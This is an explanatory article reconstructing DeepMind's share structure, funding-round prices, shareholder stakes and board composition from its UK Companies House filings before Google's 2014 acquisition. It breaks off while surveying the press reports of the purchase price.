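# DeepMind's share filings at Companies House before Google bought it in 2014

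## DeepMind and the documents a private company must file

DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and Google bought in January 2014. Until the sale it was a private company, and its shares had no public price because they did not trade on a stock exchange. Newspaper figures for the takeover, such as the £400 million in City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*, do not come from DeepMind's filings at Companies House, the United Kingdom's public register of companies. British law required DeepMind to file a document there when it issued shares or changed its internal rules, and at fixed points each year. Anyone can read these documents and work out how many shares DeepMind had, what investors paid for new ones, and who held them a few months before the sale.

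### The company's history on the register

DeepMind was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, number 07386350, with a Cambridge solicitor, Tom Pickthorn, as its only director. The numbered name suggests a shelf company, which a law firm registers in advance for a future client. According to the Companies House filing history, it became DeepMind Technologies Limited on 15 November 2010. Pickthorn resigned on 7 December, and the founders took over.

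Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former child chess prodigy, joined as a director that day and led the company. Suleyman, who looked after the business side, became company secretary, the officer responsible for statutory paperwork. Legg, a machine learning researcher from New Zealand, was the chief scientist. He and Suleyman became directors on 23 December 2011, more than a year after Hassabis, and the list of officers in Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* gives the occupation of both as "None". A list of directors therefore doesn't reliably show who founded a company, and it doesn't show who owns it.

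The list of officers also includes some of the backers. Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel set up in San Francisco, joined the board on 23 February 2011. Hassabis later recalled, in a story on the news site Pulse, that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype, became a director on the same day as Legg and Suleyman. Elon Musk is not listed because he held shares through a trust and never sat on the board.

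By the end of 2013 the board had six members: the three founders, Nosek, Tallinn and Bart Swanson, an American executive who had joined that June. All six resigned on 24 January 2014, and three new directors took over the same day, one of them an attorney with an address at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January. In the Companies House filing history, the first form recording a change of director is dated 29 January and the notice of Hassabis's resignation is dated 3 February, so the register would still have shown the old board when Google confirmed the purchase. DeepMind kept its company number and its file after the sale, and Companies House still lists it as active.

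### Shares, premium and dilution

The filings refer to ordinary shares, which are the basic class of share, and to nominal value, which is a share's fixed face value and is unrelated to the price it would sell for. Suppose a company's founders hold all 800,000 of its ordinary shares, each with a nominal value of £0.0001. Their shares have a total nominal value of 800,000 × £0.0001 = £80.

An investor now pays £1 million for 200,000 new shares, or £5 each. Their nominal value is 200,000 × £0.0001 = £20. The other £999,980 is share premium, the amount paid above nominal value, which has its own line in the accounts. The company now has a million shares. The founders own as many as before, but their stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution. People usually value a company after a funding round by multiplying the price per share by the total number of shares, which here gives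 £5 million.

That multiplication treats all the shares as equal, and they often are not. Investors in start-ups mostly buy preferred shares, a class with extra rights, which companies label Series A, Series B and so on by funding round. One common right is a liquidation preference: if someone buys the company or it winds up, the preferred holders receive a set sum before anybody else. Say the investor in the example has a preference equal to the £1 million he put in, and may instead convert his shares into ordinary ones and take his 20%. If the company sells for £2 million, 20% would be £400,000, so he takes the £1 million and the founders, with 80% of the shares, get half the money. If it sells for £10 million he converts and receives £2 million. The two choices are worth the same at £5 million. Above that price, percentages of shares and percentages of the proceeds agree; below it they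 do not. (Some preferred shares carry a preference and a part of the remainder as well, and then the two never quite agree.)

A nominal value this small makes a company's filings look odd at first sight. Suppose a second invented company, whose shares also have a nominal value of £0.0001, reports its entire share capital as £638.38. This is the nominal total and leaves out the premium, so it is no measure of what investors had paid. It does give the number of shares:

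£638.38 ÷ £0.0001 = 6,383,800

or about 6.38 million. The same division turns the nominal total in any company's filings, DeepMind's included, into a number of shares. The calculation needs every class of share to have the same nominal value, and it is only as fine as the penny: one penny of capital is 100 shares, so the last two digits of the result mean nothing.

### What each document reports

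A company that issues new shares, which the law calls an allotment, must file a return of allotment on form SH01. At the time of DeepMind's filings, the *Companies Act 2006* allowed one month for this. The current edition of the form, Companies House's *Return of allotment of shares* (2026), has boxes for the class of the new shares, their number, their nominal value and the amount paid on each one, including any premium. The form can therefore show the price per share in a funding round. If the company took something other than cash for the shares, it must describe what it received, but it need not file the contract. Earlier law required companies to file the contract, but this requirement was dropped because such contracts may contain commercially sensitive information, according to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, under *Section 555*.

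Each SH01 also includes a statement of capital, which the same notes call a "snapshot". It gives the total number of shares after the allotment, their total nominal value, and the number and rights of the shares in each class. A European directive required this statement only from public companies, but Parliament extended the requirement to private ones. Otherwise, a reader would have to add up DeepMind's allotments one by one to find the total, and any missing allotment would make it wrong.

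The SH01 has no box for the name of the person who received the shares. Shareholders' names are in the annual return, form AR01, which companies filed until 2016. The *Companies Act 2006* gave a company 28 days to file after its return date, normally the anniversary of its incorporation. DeepMind's return for 23 September 2013 reached the register on 21 October, the twenty-eighth day. A private company had to name everyone who had been a shareholder at any time during the year and give the number of shares of each class that each person held on the return date. It also had to give the number of shares transferred and the date it registered each transfer, but not the prices. Companies House's form, *Annual Return* (2016), required a full list of shareholders with the first return and every third return after that, and only the changes in between. DeepMind's 2013 return contains a full list.

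To find out what a given investor paid, a reader has to combine the annual returns with the SH01s. If someone's holding of one class rises by 100,000 shares between two annual returns, the list of transfers shows whether any of those shares came from another holder. The rest must be new, and the SH01s of that year give the price of new shares in that class. This works well if the company sold the class at a single price during the year, but if it sold at two prices, the forms alone may not show who paid which.

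DeepMind filed two SH01s at Companies House on 22 March 2012, one for an allotment on 31 January and one for an allotment on 24 February. The form for the February allotment was on time, but the one for January was about three weeks late, so anyone counting DeepMind's shares from the register in early March would have counted too few. The company was much quicker in December 2013, when it filed on the 6th for an allotment on the 2nd. That allotment came ten weeks after the date of the 2013 shareholder list, so the list cannot show who received the new shares. The next return, for the year in which Google took over, had to name everyone who had held shares during that year.

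A company's articles of association, its internal rules, set out the rights of each class of shares. A company that amends its articles must send Companies House the new text within 15 days, under the section of the *Companies Act 2006* headed *Registrar to be sent copy of amended articles*. Shareholders amend the articles by passing resolutions, and the Act's explanatory notes give the same deadline for filing any resolution that affects the company's constitution. DeepMind's file has one entry for resolutions in mid-December 2013 and three more between 23 and 31 January 2014, on either side of the sale.

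Form SH10 covers a narrower event, a change in the rights attached to existing shares. The *Companies Act 2006* gives a company a month to file it. Companies House's *Notice of particulars of variation of rights attached to shares* (2026) has little more than spaces for the date and a description of the change. DeepMind filed one on 19 December 2013, five weeks before its board resigned.

DeepMind also had to file accounts. It was small enough to file abbreviated ones, a cut-down version of the full accounts that its shareholders received. These contained a balance sheet and some notes but no profit and loss account, so the public could not see what the company earned or what it spent on salaries. The balance sheet does show share premium, which can be used to check the SH01s, because the premium on all the allotments up to that date should add up to roughly the same sum. It also shows the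 accumulated loss, and subtracting one year's figure from the next gives the loss for the period between. DeepMind's figures for 31 December 2012 reached the register on 23 October 2013, nearly ten months later. Small companies can no longer file abbreviated accounts. The *Guide to the new small company accounts filing requirements* from ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, records their abolition, and Companies House's *accounts advice for small companies* (2016) dates the new rules to accounting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2016.

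### What a company need not report

The largest gap in these filings is the price Google paid for DeepMind. When a company issues new shares, it receives the money and records it on form SH01. Google bought existing shares, so the money went to the shareholders. DeepMind allotted no shares in the sale and therefore had no SH01 to file for it. The annual return required only the number of shares transferred and the dates.

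Share options are missing as well. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, and start-ups often give options to staff as part of their pay. The statement of capital counts only shares that exist, and an option does not become a share until the holder exercises it. If employees of the invented company hold options over 50,000 shares and exercise them all on the day of the sale, the investor's 200,000 shares fall from 20% of the million on the register to 200,000 ÷ 1,050,000, or about 19%, of the shares the buyer acquires. At a price of £10 million, that takes nearly £100,000 off his £2 million, ignoring what the employees pay for their shares. Percentages worked out from DeepMind's lists may be too high for the same reason, and the lists do not show by how much.

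The annual return gave each shareholder's name as it appeared in the company's register of members. If the shareholder was an investment company or a trust, the return had to give only that name, not the people behind it. Pulse reports that Musk's shares were held in the name of the Elon Musk Revocable Trust, which makes them easy to recognise, but a reader could not identify a company's owner from a neutral name. The law tightened after DeepMind's sale. A 2015 Act replaced the annual return with a yearly confirmation statement and, according to Company Law Club's *Annual return*, introduced a register of people with significant control over a company.

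### Where to read the documents

The Companies House website lists DeepMind's filings by date under its company number and provides the documents as PDFs. The writer Gwern Branwen keeps copies of several on his own site, including two annual returns from 2011, one from 2012, and the accounts for the years before the sale. While DeepMind was independent, its register of members was a more current source than either site. Every company must keep such a register, and French (2019), in *Transparency*, a chapter of a company law textbook, explains that anyone may ask to inspect it for a proper purpose. DeepMind's register would have included the names from the December 2013 allotment.

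French also says Companies House did little to verify what it received. It had to register the information that companies sent in, including the numbers DeepMind supplied, but did not have to check that it was accurate. Knowingly or recklessly filing something misleading was a crime, however.

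## What the allotment returns, articles and accounts show about share classes and prices

DeepMind had 2.8 million shares at the end of 2010 and 16.4 million after Google took over in January 2014. Most of the new shares went to investors in three funding rounds. The company's returns give the share price in the first two rounds, and a likely price for the third can be calculated from the accounts.

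### The number of shares after each allotment

The filing history in Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists the allotments. Dividing the total nominal capital after each allotment by £0.0001 gives the number of shares. For the last row of the table, Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives the number of shares from an annual return, and the nominal capital is calculated from that number.

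| Date of allotment | Total nominal capital (from the filings) | Total shares (calculated) | New shares (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2010 | £280.00 | 2,800,000 | – |
| 25 February 2011 | £638.38 | 6,383,800 | 3,583,800 |
| 28 December 2011 | £906.43 | 9,064,300 | 2,680,500 |
| 31 January 2012 | £929.31 | 9,293,100 | 228,800 |
| Between 31 January and 12 March 2012 | £931.12 | 9,311,200 | 18,100 |
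| Between 31 January and 12 March 2012 | £1,044.12 | 10,441,200 | 1,130,000 |
| 12 March 2012 | £1,058.24 | 10,582,400 | 141,200 |
| 28 March 2013 | £1,209.7495 | 12,097,495 | 1,515,100 |
| Between 28 March and 14 June 2013 | £1,255.5414 | 12,555,414 | 457,919 |
| 14 June 2013 | £1,309.1576 | 13,091,576 | 536,162 |
| 2 December 2013 | £1,550.62 | 15,506,200 | 2,414,600 |
| After 24 January 2014 | £1,640.64 (calculated) | 16,406,358 (from the return) | 900,200 |

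The totals for March to June 2013 are given to four decimal places, so those share counts are exact. Where totals are given in whole pennies, the share counts are accurate to about 100 shares. The tiny nominal value probably dates from 22 December 2010, when DeepMind sub-divided its shares, splitting each one into smaller shares.

### The first two rounds

DeepMind first raised outside money in February 2011, two days after Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joined the board. It issued 2,996,998 Series A shares at £0.5714 each, and 586,754 ordinary shares whose price is a little harder to work out.

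An annual return had to state the amount paid on each share, including any premium, under the section of the Companies Act headed *A company's annual return* (2012). Where a company has sold one class at several prices, a single figure for that class can only be an average. DeepMind's 2012 return gives £0.0991 for the ordinary shares. By then there were 3,386,754 of them: the original 2.8 million and the 586,754 from February 2011. If the original holders paid only the nominal value, £280 in all, and the later buyers paid the Series A price, the average comes to:

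(£280 + 586,754 × £0.5714) ÷ 3,386,754 = £0.0991

The match makes it very likely that both classes sold at the same price, although one carried extra rights. Tax is a possible reason to pay as much for an ordinary share. Britain's Enterprise Investment Scheme gives tax relief to individuals who back small companies, but not on shares with a preferential claim to the company's assets in a winding-up.

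At that price the round raised about £2.05 million:

- Series A: 2,996,998 × £0.5714 = £1,712,485
- Ordinary: 586,754 × £0.5714 = £335,271

DeepMind then had 6,383,752 shares, which at £0.5714 each made the company worth about £3.65 million. At the same price, the 2.8 million shares that existed before the round were worth £1,599,920, so the two sides probably valued the company at £1.6 million and divided that by the number of shares.

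The second round was much bigger. Between 28 December 2011 and 12 March 2012 DeepMind issued 4,198,594 shares at £3.5237 each:

4,198,594 × £3.5237 = £14,794,586

DeepMind raised the money in five allotments of shares. The first brought in about £9.4 million, five days after Jaan Tallinn became a director. The third, of about 18,100 shares, brought in about £64,000, and the fourth about £4 million. The share price was 6.2 times that of February 2011, ten months earlier, and valued DeepMind at £22.5 million before the new money and £37.3 million after it.

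The 2.8 million original shares, the 586,754 other ordinary shares, the Series A and the second round add up to 10,582,346 shares, with a nominal value of £1,058.23. This is within a penny of the total on the register after the last allotment of the round, £1,058.24.

The accounts provide a check on the prices. At those prices, DeepMind should have received £16,842,622 for its shares by the end of 2012. Subtracting the nominal value leaves an expected share premium of £16,841,563, but the balance sheet shows £16,715,682, which is £125,881, or about 0.7%, less than expected. Legal fees could explain the difference, because the Companies Act lets a company charge the costs of issuing shares against the premium on them.

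The balance sheet also supports the price of the February 2011 ordinary shares. It shows about £209,000 more premium than the £16,506,351 from the two preferred issues. Costs can only reduce the premium, so the ordinary shares must have brought in at least the difference. Their buyers therefore paid at least £0.36 a share, far above the nominal value.

### The third round and the December allotment

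DeepMind's share premium rose by £24,683,604 during 2013. The company issued shares four times that year, with three issues between March and June and one in December. The price of the third round depends on which of those shares investors paid for.

If the buyers of all the new shares paid the same price, it was about £5.01:

£24,683,604 ÷ 4,923,854 = £5.01

If nearly all the money came from the 2,509,230 shares issued between March and June, the price was almost twice as high:

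£24,683,604 ÷ 2,509,230 = £9.84

The shareholder lists suggest the higher price. Between the 2012 and 2014 lists, the combined holding of Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman grew by 2,414,683 shares, and the December allotment was about 2,414,624 shares. The difference of 59 shares is less than a penny of nominal capital, so rounding alone could explain it. The three founders appear to have received the whole December allotment.

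The founders can't have paid the investors' price of £9.84 a share for the December allotment. That would have cost them £23.8 million, nearly all of the year's share premium, and left less than £1 million for the 2.5 million shares issued from March to June. Those shares would then have sold for roughly 37p each, when investors had paid £3.52 a year earlier. The founders more likely paid the nominal value, about £241 in total, or not much more.

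The exact price of the third round was probably £9.90. Issue costs would have pulled the calculated figure of £9.84 slightly below the true price, as they seem to have done in the earlier rounds. Pulse reports that Elon Musk's trust held 505,051 shares, and at £9.90 these come to almost exactly £5 million:

505,051 × £9.90 = £5,000,005

Dividing £5 million by £9.90 and rounding up gives 505,051 shares, as one share fewer would have cost £4,999,995. The March allotment, calculated using the exact total for the end of 2012, was 1,515,149 shares. At £9.90 each, they cost £14,999,975, which is also close to a round sum, £25 short of £15 million.

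Prices of £9.90 and £4.95 a share both produce round sums, so round sums alone don't establish the price. At £4.95, Musk's shares would have cost £2.5 million and the March allotment £7.5 million. But selling every share issued in 2013 at £4.95 would have raised only £24.37 million, about £310,000 less than the recorded rise in share premium, and issue costs would widen the shortfall. Investors could have paid £4.95 only if the founders had paid more than £12 million of their own money for the December shares.

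At £9.90, the shares issued from March to June would have raised £24,841,377. The premium in the accounts is £157,522, or about 0.6%, lower than expected, similar to the 0.7% gap for the earlier rounds. So the third round probably raised about £24.8 million, valuing the company at £104.8 million (roughly $160 million at the time) before the new money and £129.6 million after it. The American law firm Cooley put the median for Series B rounds in the last quarter of 2013 at just over $40 million.

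This reconstruction rests on some assumptions. Musk's shares count as evidence only if he bought them all in the 2013 round. The 2014 list doesn't show when the founders received their extra shares. Some could have come from other shareholders, and part of the December allotment could have gone to somebody else. In that case, the close match between 2,414,683 and 2,414,624 would be a remarkable coincidence.

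The prices on the SH01s for the four 2013 allotments would show whether the £9.90 is right. The September 2013 annual return also had to give the amount paid, so it is a second check on the March to June shares. The SH01 for the December allotment should give the class of the shares as well as the price, and the articles then in force would set out the rights of that class.

If the founders did receive the December shares, every other holder was diluted. An investor with 10% of the company on 1 December would have had about 8.4% the next day. Multiplying the new total of 15.5 million shares by £9.90 gives £153.5 million, but that is not a sound valuation, because DeepMind's assets had hardly changed since the day before and nobody had paid £9.90 for the new shares.

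### Votes, conversion and liquidation preference

The terms of preferred shares don't all appear in the same filing. Under *A company's annual return*, as it stood in April 2012, a company had to give only the voting rights of each class. Two classes with the same votes could look alike in the return even if one had a first claim on millions of pounds, so a return that mentions no liquidation preference is poor evidence that the company had none.

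The Companies House form SH01 also has a space for the "prescribed particulars" of each share class, which are its voting rights, its rights to dividends, its rights to a share of the company's capital (including in a winding-up), and whether the company can or must buy the shares back. These particulars include any liquidation preference but not conversion rights, which a reader has to look for in the articles.

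Whether a preference applies to a takeover also depends on the articles. Google left the company in existence, so a preference that applied only in a winding-up would have given investors nothing extra. Investors' lawyers usually add a clause requiring the sellers to divide the price in the same order as the company's assets would be divided in a winding-up. DeepMind filed a set of articles on 8 March 2011, the same day as the SH01 for the first round, and a resolution three days later. The original Series A terms should be in those articles, and any amended articles filed later would show the terms for the newer shares.

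The change in share rights that DeepMind reported in December 2013 may be connected with that month's allotment. Companies House received the resolutions on 16 December and the SH10 on 19 December. If the company met the legal deadlines, shareholders passed the resolutions on or after 1 December, and the variation took effect on or after 19 November. Both periods include 2 December, the date of the allotment that seems to have gone to the founders. The three filings may well belong to one transaction, in which investors accepted dilution and the company rewrote the rights of its shares to accommodate the new ones. One common arrangement is to give founders or staff shares that receive money only if the company sells for more than a set sum, which keeps their value low on the day of issue. The dates are consistent with such an arrangement, but also with a simple gift of ordinary shares.

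Going by the same deadline, shareholders passed the first of the January 2014 resolutions on or after 8 January, so that resolution could have prepared the company for the sale. The last resolution could date from before or after the change of owner.

The total number of shares also rose by about 900,000 between the December allotment and the 2014 return. A likely reason is that employees exercised share options to take part in the sale.

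The 2014 return lists a single class of ordinary shares, so the preferred shares had been converted by then. The conversion was apparently one for one, because the 505,051 shares in the name of Musk's trust are exactly the number that £5 million would have bought at £9.90 before any conversion. The return doesn't show whether the conversion came before or after the sale to Google. Investors may have converted their shares before selling them, in which case any preferential rights had ended by the time Google paid. Or they may have sold preferred shares to Google, which then simplified the share structure of a company it wholly owned.

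### How a preference would change the split

How much this matters depends on the kind of preference. Suppose that DeepMind's investors, like the one in the invented example, could either take their money back or convert. The preferences would total about £41.3 million:

£1.71 million + £14.79 million + £24.84 million = £41.35 million

The third-round investors, who paid the most, would be the last to convert. They would convert once an ordinary share was worth more than £9.90, or about £162 million for all 16,406,358 shares. At the £400 million that City A.M. reported, everyone would convert and the preference would make no difference.

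It would matter if the investors could take their money back and also a part of the remainder, which lawyers call participation. At £400 million, the first £41.35 million would go to the preferred holders, and all 16.4 million shares would divide the other £358.65 million equally:

£358.65 million ÷ 16,406,358 = £21.86 per share

Without a preference, each share would receive £24.38. With the preferences, an ordinary share would receive £21.86, about 10% less. A third-round share would receive £31.76, made up of its £9.90 preference and the same £21.86. Series A investors would receive £22.43 a share, less than under an equal split, because their preference is only 57p and they would help pay for the £9.90 a share that went to the latest investors.

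Cooley found full participation in only 18% of the venture deals it counted in 2013, the lowest level in several years. That makes an equal split the better guess for DeepMind, but only the articles in force on the day of the sale, including any changes made by the December and January resolutions, could show the actual terms.

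## What the shareholder lists show about founders and backers

When Google bought DeepMind, the three founders together owned about 31% of the shares and Founders Fund owned about 27%. In mid-2013 the fund probably owned more than the founders, with 34% to their 20%. These percentages are the holdings listed in DeepMind's annual returns divided by the total number of shares. The 2014 return, which covers the sale, is easy to misread.

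### The founders in 2011 and 2012

DeepMind's first annual return reached Companies House on 1 November 2011 and lists the shareholders as of 23 September that year. Hassabis had 2,222,500 ordinary shares, Legg 245,000 and Suleyman 157,500, a combined 2,625,000. The 2012 return gives the same figures for all three.

The founders had probably held these shares since December 2010, when the company had 2.8 million. If so, their stakes before the first funding round were:

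- Hassabis: 2,222,500 ÷ 2,800,000 = 79.4%
- Legg: 245,000 ÷ 2,800,000 = 8.75%
- Suleyman: 157,500 ÷ 2,800,000 = 5.6%

Other people held the remaining 175,000 shares. Among the co-founders, Hassabis had nine times as many shares as Legg and fourteen times as many as Suleyman.

The founders kept all their shares through the first two funding rounds, while the company issued millions of new ones to investors. Hassabis's stake fell from 79% to 35% in February 2011 and to 21% by March 2012. The three founders' combined stake fell from 94% to 41%, then to 25%, and they never regained a majority.

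Partnerships belonging to Founders Fund were the largest holders of Series A shares, but the fund may not have had more shares than the founders at that point. It would have needed about 88% of the 2,996,998 Series A shares to pass the founders' 2,625,000 shares, unless it had also bought ordinary shares.

### How to read the 2014 return

The 2014 return describes the company on 23 September 2014, eight months after the sale, when Google owned all of it. It lists the earlier shareholders because they had held shares during the year, but their holdings on that date were zero, so the useful figure is the number of shares each had transferred.

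The return dates these transfers 17 March 2014, about seven weeks after Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January. This is the date of registration, which can be later than the date of the sale, so it doesn't show that the founders kept their shares until March. Stamp duty, a tax on share purchases, may explain the delay, because a company in Britain normally can't register a transfer until the buyer has paid it.

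Pulse took the main figures from this return. The percentages here are calculated from its total of 16,406,358 shares.

| Holder | Shares | Percentage of the total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk Revocable Trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.08% |
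| Everyone else (calculated) | 6,358,011 | 38.8% |

The total is uncertain because DeepMind issued about 900,000 of these shares after the December 2013 allotment. They belong in the total if they went to employees who exercised options for the sale, but if Google bought some of them later to put money into its new subsidiary, those don't count and the sellers' percentages were slightly higher. Leaving out all 900,000 gives Hassabis 22.2% instead of 20.9%, and Founders Fund 29.0% instead of 27.4%.

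Because the return covers a whole year, adding up the transfers could also count some shares twice. If one investor sold shares to another in November and the second then sold them to Google, the same shares would appear in two entries. The registration dates should distinguish the two transfers.

### Founders Fund against the founders

Pulse reported that Founders Fund owned more shares than all three founders when Google bought the company. Its own figures show the opposite:

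3,435,605 + 867,672 + 736,406 = 5,039,683

That is 549,196 more than the fund's 4,490,487. The fund did have more than any one founder.

The claim would probably have been right in the summer of 2013. DeepMind had 13,091,576 shares after the June allotment. If the founders still had their original holdings, and Founders Fund already had everything it later sold to Google, the stakes were:

- Founders Fund: 4,490,487 ÷ 13,091,576 = 34.3%
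- The three founders: 2,625,000 ÷ 13,091,576 = 20.1%

The assumption about Founders Fund is fairly safe. If the later shares went to the founders and staff, the fund could only have added to its stake after June by buying from another shareholder.

The next table shows the percentages from the first allotment to the sale. The December row is based on the assumption that the founders received all the shares allotted that month.

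| Date | Hassabis | Legg | Suleyman | Three founders | Founders Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 79.4% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 93.8% | none |
| February 2011 | 34.8% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 41.1% | – |
| March 2012 | 21.0% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 24.8% | – |
| June 2013 | 17.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 20.1% | 34.3% |
| December 2013 | 22.2% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 32.5% | 29.0% |
| Sale, January 2014 | 20.9% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 30.7% | 27.4% |

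The new shares also changed the balance among the founders. Hassabis gained 1,213,105, Suleyman 710,172 and Legg 491,406. Hassabis received half of the new shares, but his holding grew by only 55% because he already had so many. Legg's holding tripled. Suleyman's grew to five and a half times its earlier size and overtook Legg's.

If the founders had received nothing in December and everything else had stayed the same, they would have owned about 19% at the sale and Founders Fund 32%.

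Readers can check much of this against the annual return for 23 September 2013, the last shareholder list from before the sale. If it shows the founders holding 2,625,000 shares between them, they got their extra shares later, as the December allotment suggests. The 34% figure is right if the return shows Founders Fund holding 4,490,487 shares.

Gwern Branwen's site may have a copy of the 2013 list under the wrong year. Two documents there are labelled as annual returns from 2011, but Companies House received only one return that year. One of the two gives the company's address as Fountain House in the City of London. According to Companies House, DeepMind moved there in August 2012, so that document must be a later return. Branwen has another document labelled 2012, so the misdated one may well be from 2013. Its statement of capital would confirm the year, since the total should be 10,582,346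 shares if the return is from September 2012 and 13,091,576 if it is from September 2013.

### Backers and the names they used

Founders Fund's 4,490,487 shares are the total of more than one entry on the shareholder list. A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors every few years, usually through a new partnership each time, and several of its partnerships may invest in the same company. Each partnership is listed separately, so counting only the largest entry understates the firm's stake. It would also be wrong to say that Peter Thiel personally owned 27% of DeepMind, because most of the money in such partnerships normally comes from other people.

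Founders Fund's final holding was 1,493,489 shares larger than the whole Series A, so it must have kept investing after the first round or bought shares from other holders. The holding was equal to 44% of the 10,291,576 shares that investors bought across the three rounds. City A.M. called both Founders Fund and Musk's trust "small investors" in its report of the sale. That was fair for the trust, which had 3%, but not for Founders Fund, which was the largest shareholder.

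The creator of a revocable trust can cancel it and take back what is in it, so it is reasonable to treat the trust's shares as Musk's own. The trust's percentage fell from 3.9% in June 2013 to 3.1% at the sale, probably because DeepMind issued more shares in between.

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was working part-time for Google when it bought DeepMind, so he was selling his shares to his own employer. His holding was tiny, but its size suggests when he got it. At the first-round price of £0.5714, his shares come to almost exactly £7,500:

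13,126 × £0.5714 = £7,500.20

Hinton's shareholding was the smallest that would have cost at least £7,500 at the February 2011 price. At the later rounds' prices of £3.5237 and £9.90 a share, it would have cost about £46,250 and £129,950, neither of which is as round a figure. Hinton may therefore have bought his shares in February 2011, as one of DeepMind's first outside shareholders. He could also have received £7,500 worth of shares in return for advice. The September 2011 list would show whether he had them by then.

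Horizons Ventures, which invests money for the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, is harder to find. Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) named it as an investor alongside Founders Fund and Jaan Tallinn, but Pulse gives no figure for it. Its shares may be on the 2014 list under the name of a holding company, in which case a search for "Horizons" would find nothing. Linking an unfamiliar company on the list to Horizons would require a document from outside the list, such as the company's own registration.

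The numbers do put a ceiling on the firm's stake. Taking the shares of Founders Fund, Musk and Hinton away from those sold in the three rounds leaves about 5.28 million, or 32% of the company at the sale. Horizons had to share that with Tallinn and all the other investors. (This assumes that it didn't buy shares from founders or staff.)

Tallinn wrote in 2025 that he did not take part in the first round, but that his investment fund joined the second and third, which he called Series B and Series C. The fund "ended up with about 1% stake in the company". One per cent of 16,406,358 shares is about 164,000. These would have cost about £580,000 if the fund had bought them all in the second round, or £1.6 million at the likely price of the third.

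His account fits the register, since he joined the board just before the second round. If he remembers correctly, neither he nor his fund should be on the September 2011 list, and the fund should be on the 2012 one. It is unclear which name the shares would be listed under. The list of officers at Companies House gives his business address as Ambient Sound Investments, an Estonian investment company, but a director's address doesn't show who held his shares.

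### Who controlled the company

In reply to Pulse, a DeepMind spokesperson said that Founders Fund had one representative on the board, Luke Nosek, and that "the founders always held a board majority". The dates at Companies House support the majority claim for only part of the period before Google bought the company.

| Period | Founders on the board | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2010 to 23 February 2011 | Hassabis | none |
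| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis | Luke Nosek, David Gammon |
| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Jaan Tallinn |
| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn, Bart Swanson |

For ten months in 2011, Hassabis was one of three directors. Suleyman was company secretary, a role with no vote on the board. The founders then held three of the five seats for almost eighteen months. They lost their majority when Swanson joined as the sixth director, and they still held three of the six seats when Google bought the company.

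Outside directors tended to join just before funding rounds. Nosek and Tallinn joined just before the first two, and Swanson joined three days before the allotment of 14 June 2013. The register lists Swanson as an "Executive" and doesn't link him to any investor. A larger holding didn't guarantee a board seat. Tallinn had a seat with about 1% of the company, while Musk held 3% and had none.

The spokesperson could still be right for several reasons. A company's articles can give some directors more than one vote each, and investors sometimes agree to this so that founders keep control even when outnumbered on the board. The articles can also give the chair a casting vote when the board is tied, which is the default for British private companies. If Hassabis chaired the board from June 2013, the founders could therefore have won any vote on which they agreed. A casting vote would not have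 helped him in 2011, when the other two directors could outvote him. The founders may also have had a right to appoint more directors that year and not used it.

The articles filed in March 2011 should show whether Hassabis had extra votes on that first board. For the later boards, the most promising documents are the resolutions Companies House received on 27 January 2012, the same day as the forms appointing Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn. But the founders' right to appoint directors could also have been in a shareholders' agreement, a private contract that companies usually don't have to file.

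Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director with more than half of the votes and change the articles with three-quarters. If every DeepMind share carried one vote, Founders Fund could have blocked a change to the articles in the summer of 2013 with its 34%. To remove Hassabis from the board, the fund would have needed the support of other shareholders with about 16%. The founders held 20% that summer and could not have blocked a change to the articles without help, but after the December allotment they could.

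Votes within a single class could have given the founders more power than their 20% suggests. Unless its articles say otherwise, a company needs the consent of holders of three-quarters of a class of shares to change that class's rights. In 2012 the founders had 2,625,000 of the 3,386,754 ordinary shares, or 77.5%, enough to give or refuse that consent. Issuing only 113,247 new ordinary shares to other people would have taken them below 75%. If the December 2013 change in share rights affected the ordinary shares, the founders may have been able to approve it for that class by themselves, but a change to the preferred shares would have needed the investors' consent.

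## How reporters put a value on the deal and on each stake

Reporters took the size of each stake from DeepMind's filings and the takeover price from unnamed sources. Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but declined to say what it had paid. By the following afternoon, the press had published prices from $400 million to £400 million (about $660 million at the time). Founders Fund's 27.4% could therefore have been worth between $109 million and $181 million.

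### The prices reported in January 2014

Re/code, an American technology news site, published the first figure, $400 million. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quoted the passage, in which Re/code called the deal "in large part an artificial intelligence talent acquisition". Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014) pointed out in their story for Reuters that Re/code had not disclosed where it got the price. The games magazine MCV, in *Theme Park lead programmer sells AI start-up to Google for $400m*, converted the sum to £242 million, which gives the exchange rate:

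$400 million ÷ £242 million = $1.653 to the pound

A second figure had appeared by 27 January. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) put the price at more than $500 million, or £302 million, and *Google buys artificial intelligence startup in UK* (2014), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, gave it as "reportedly $500 million".

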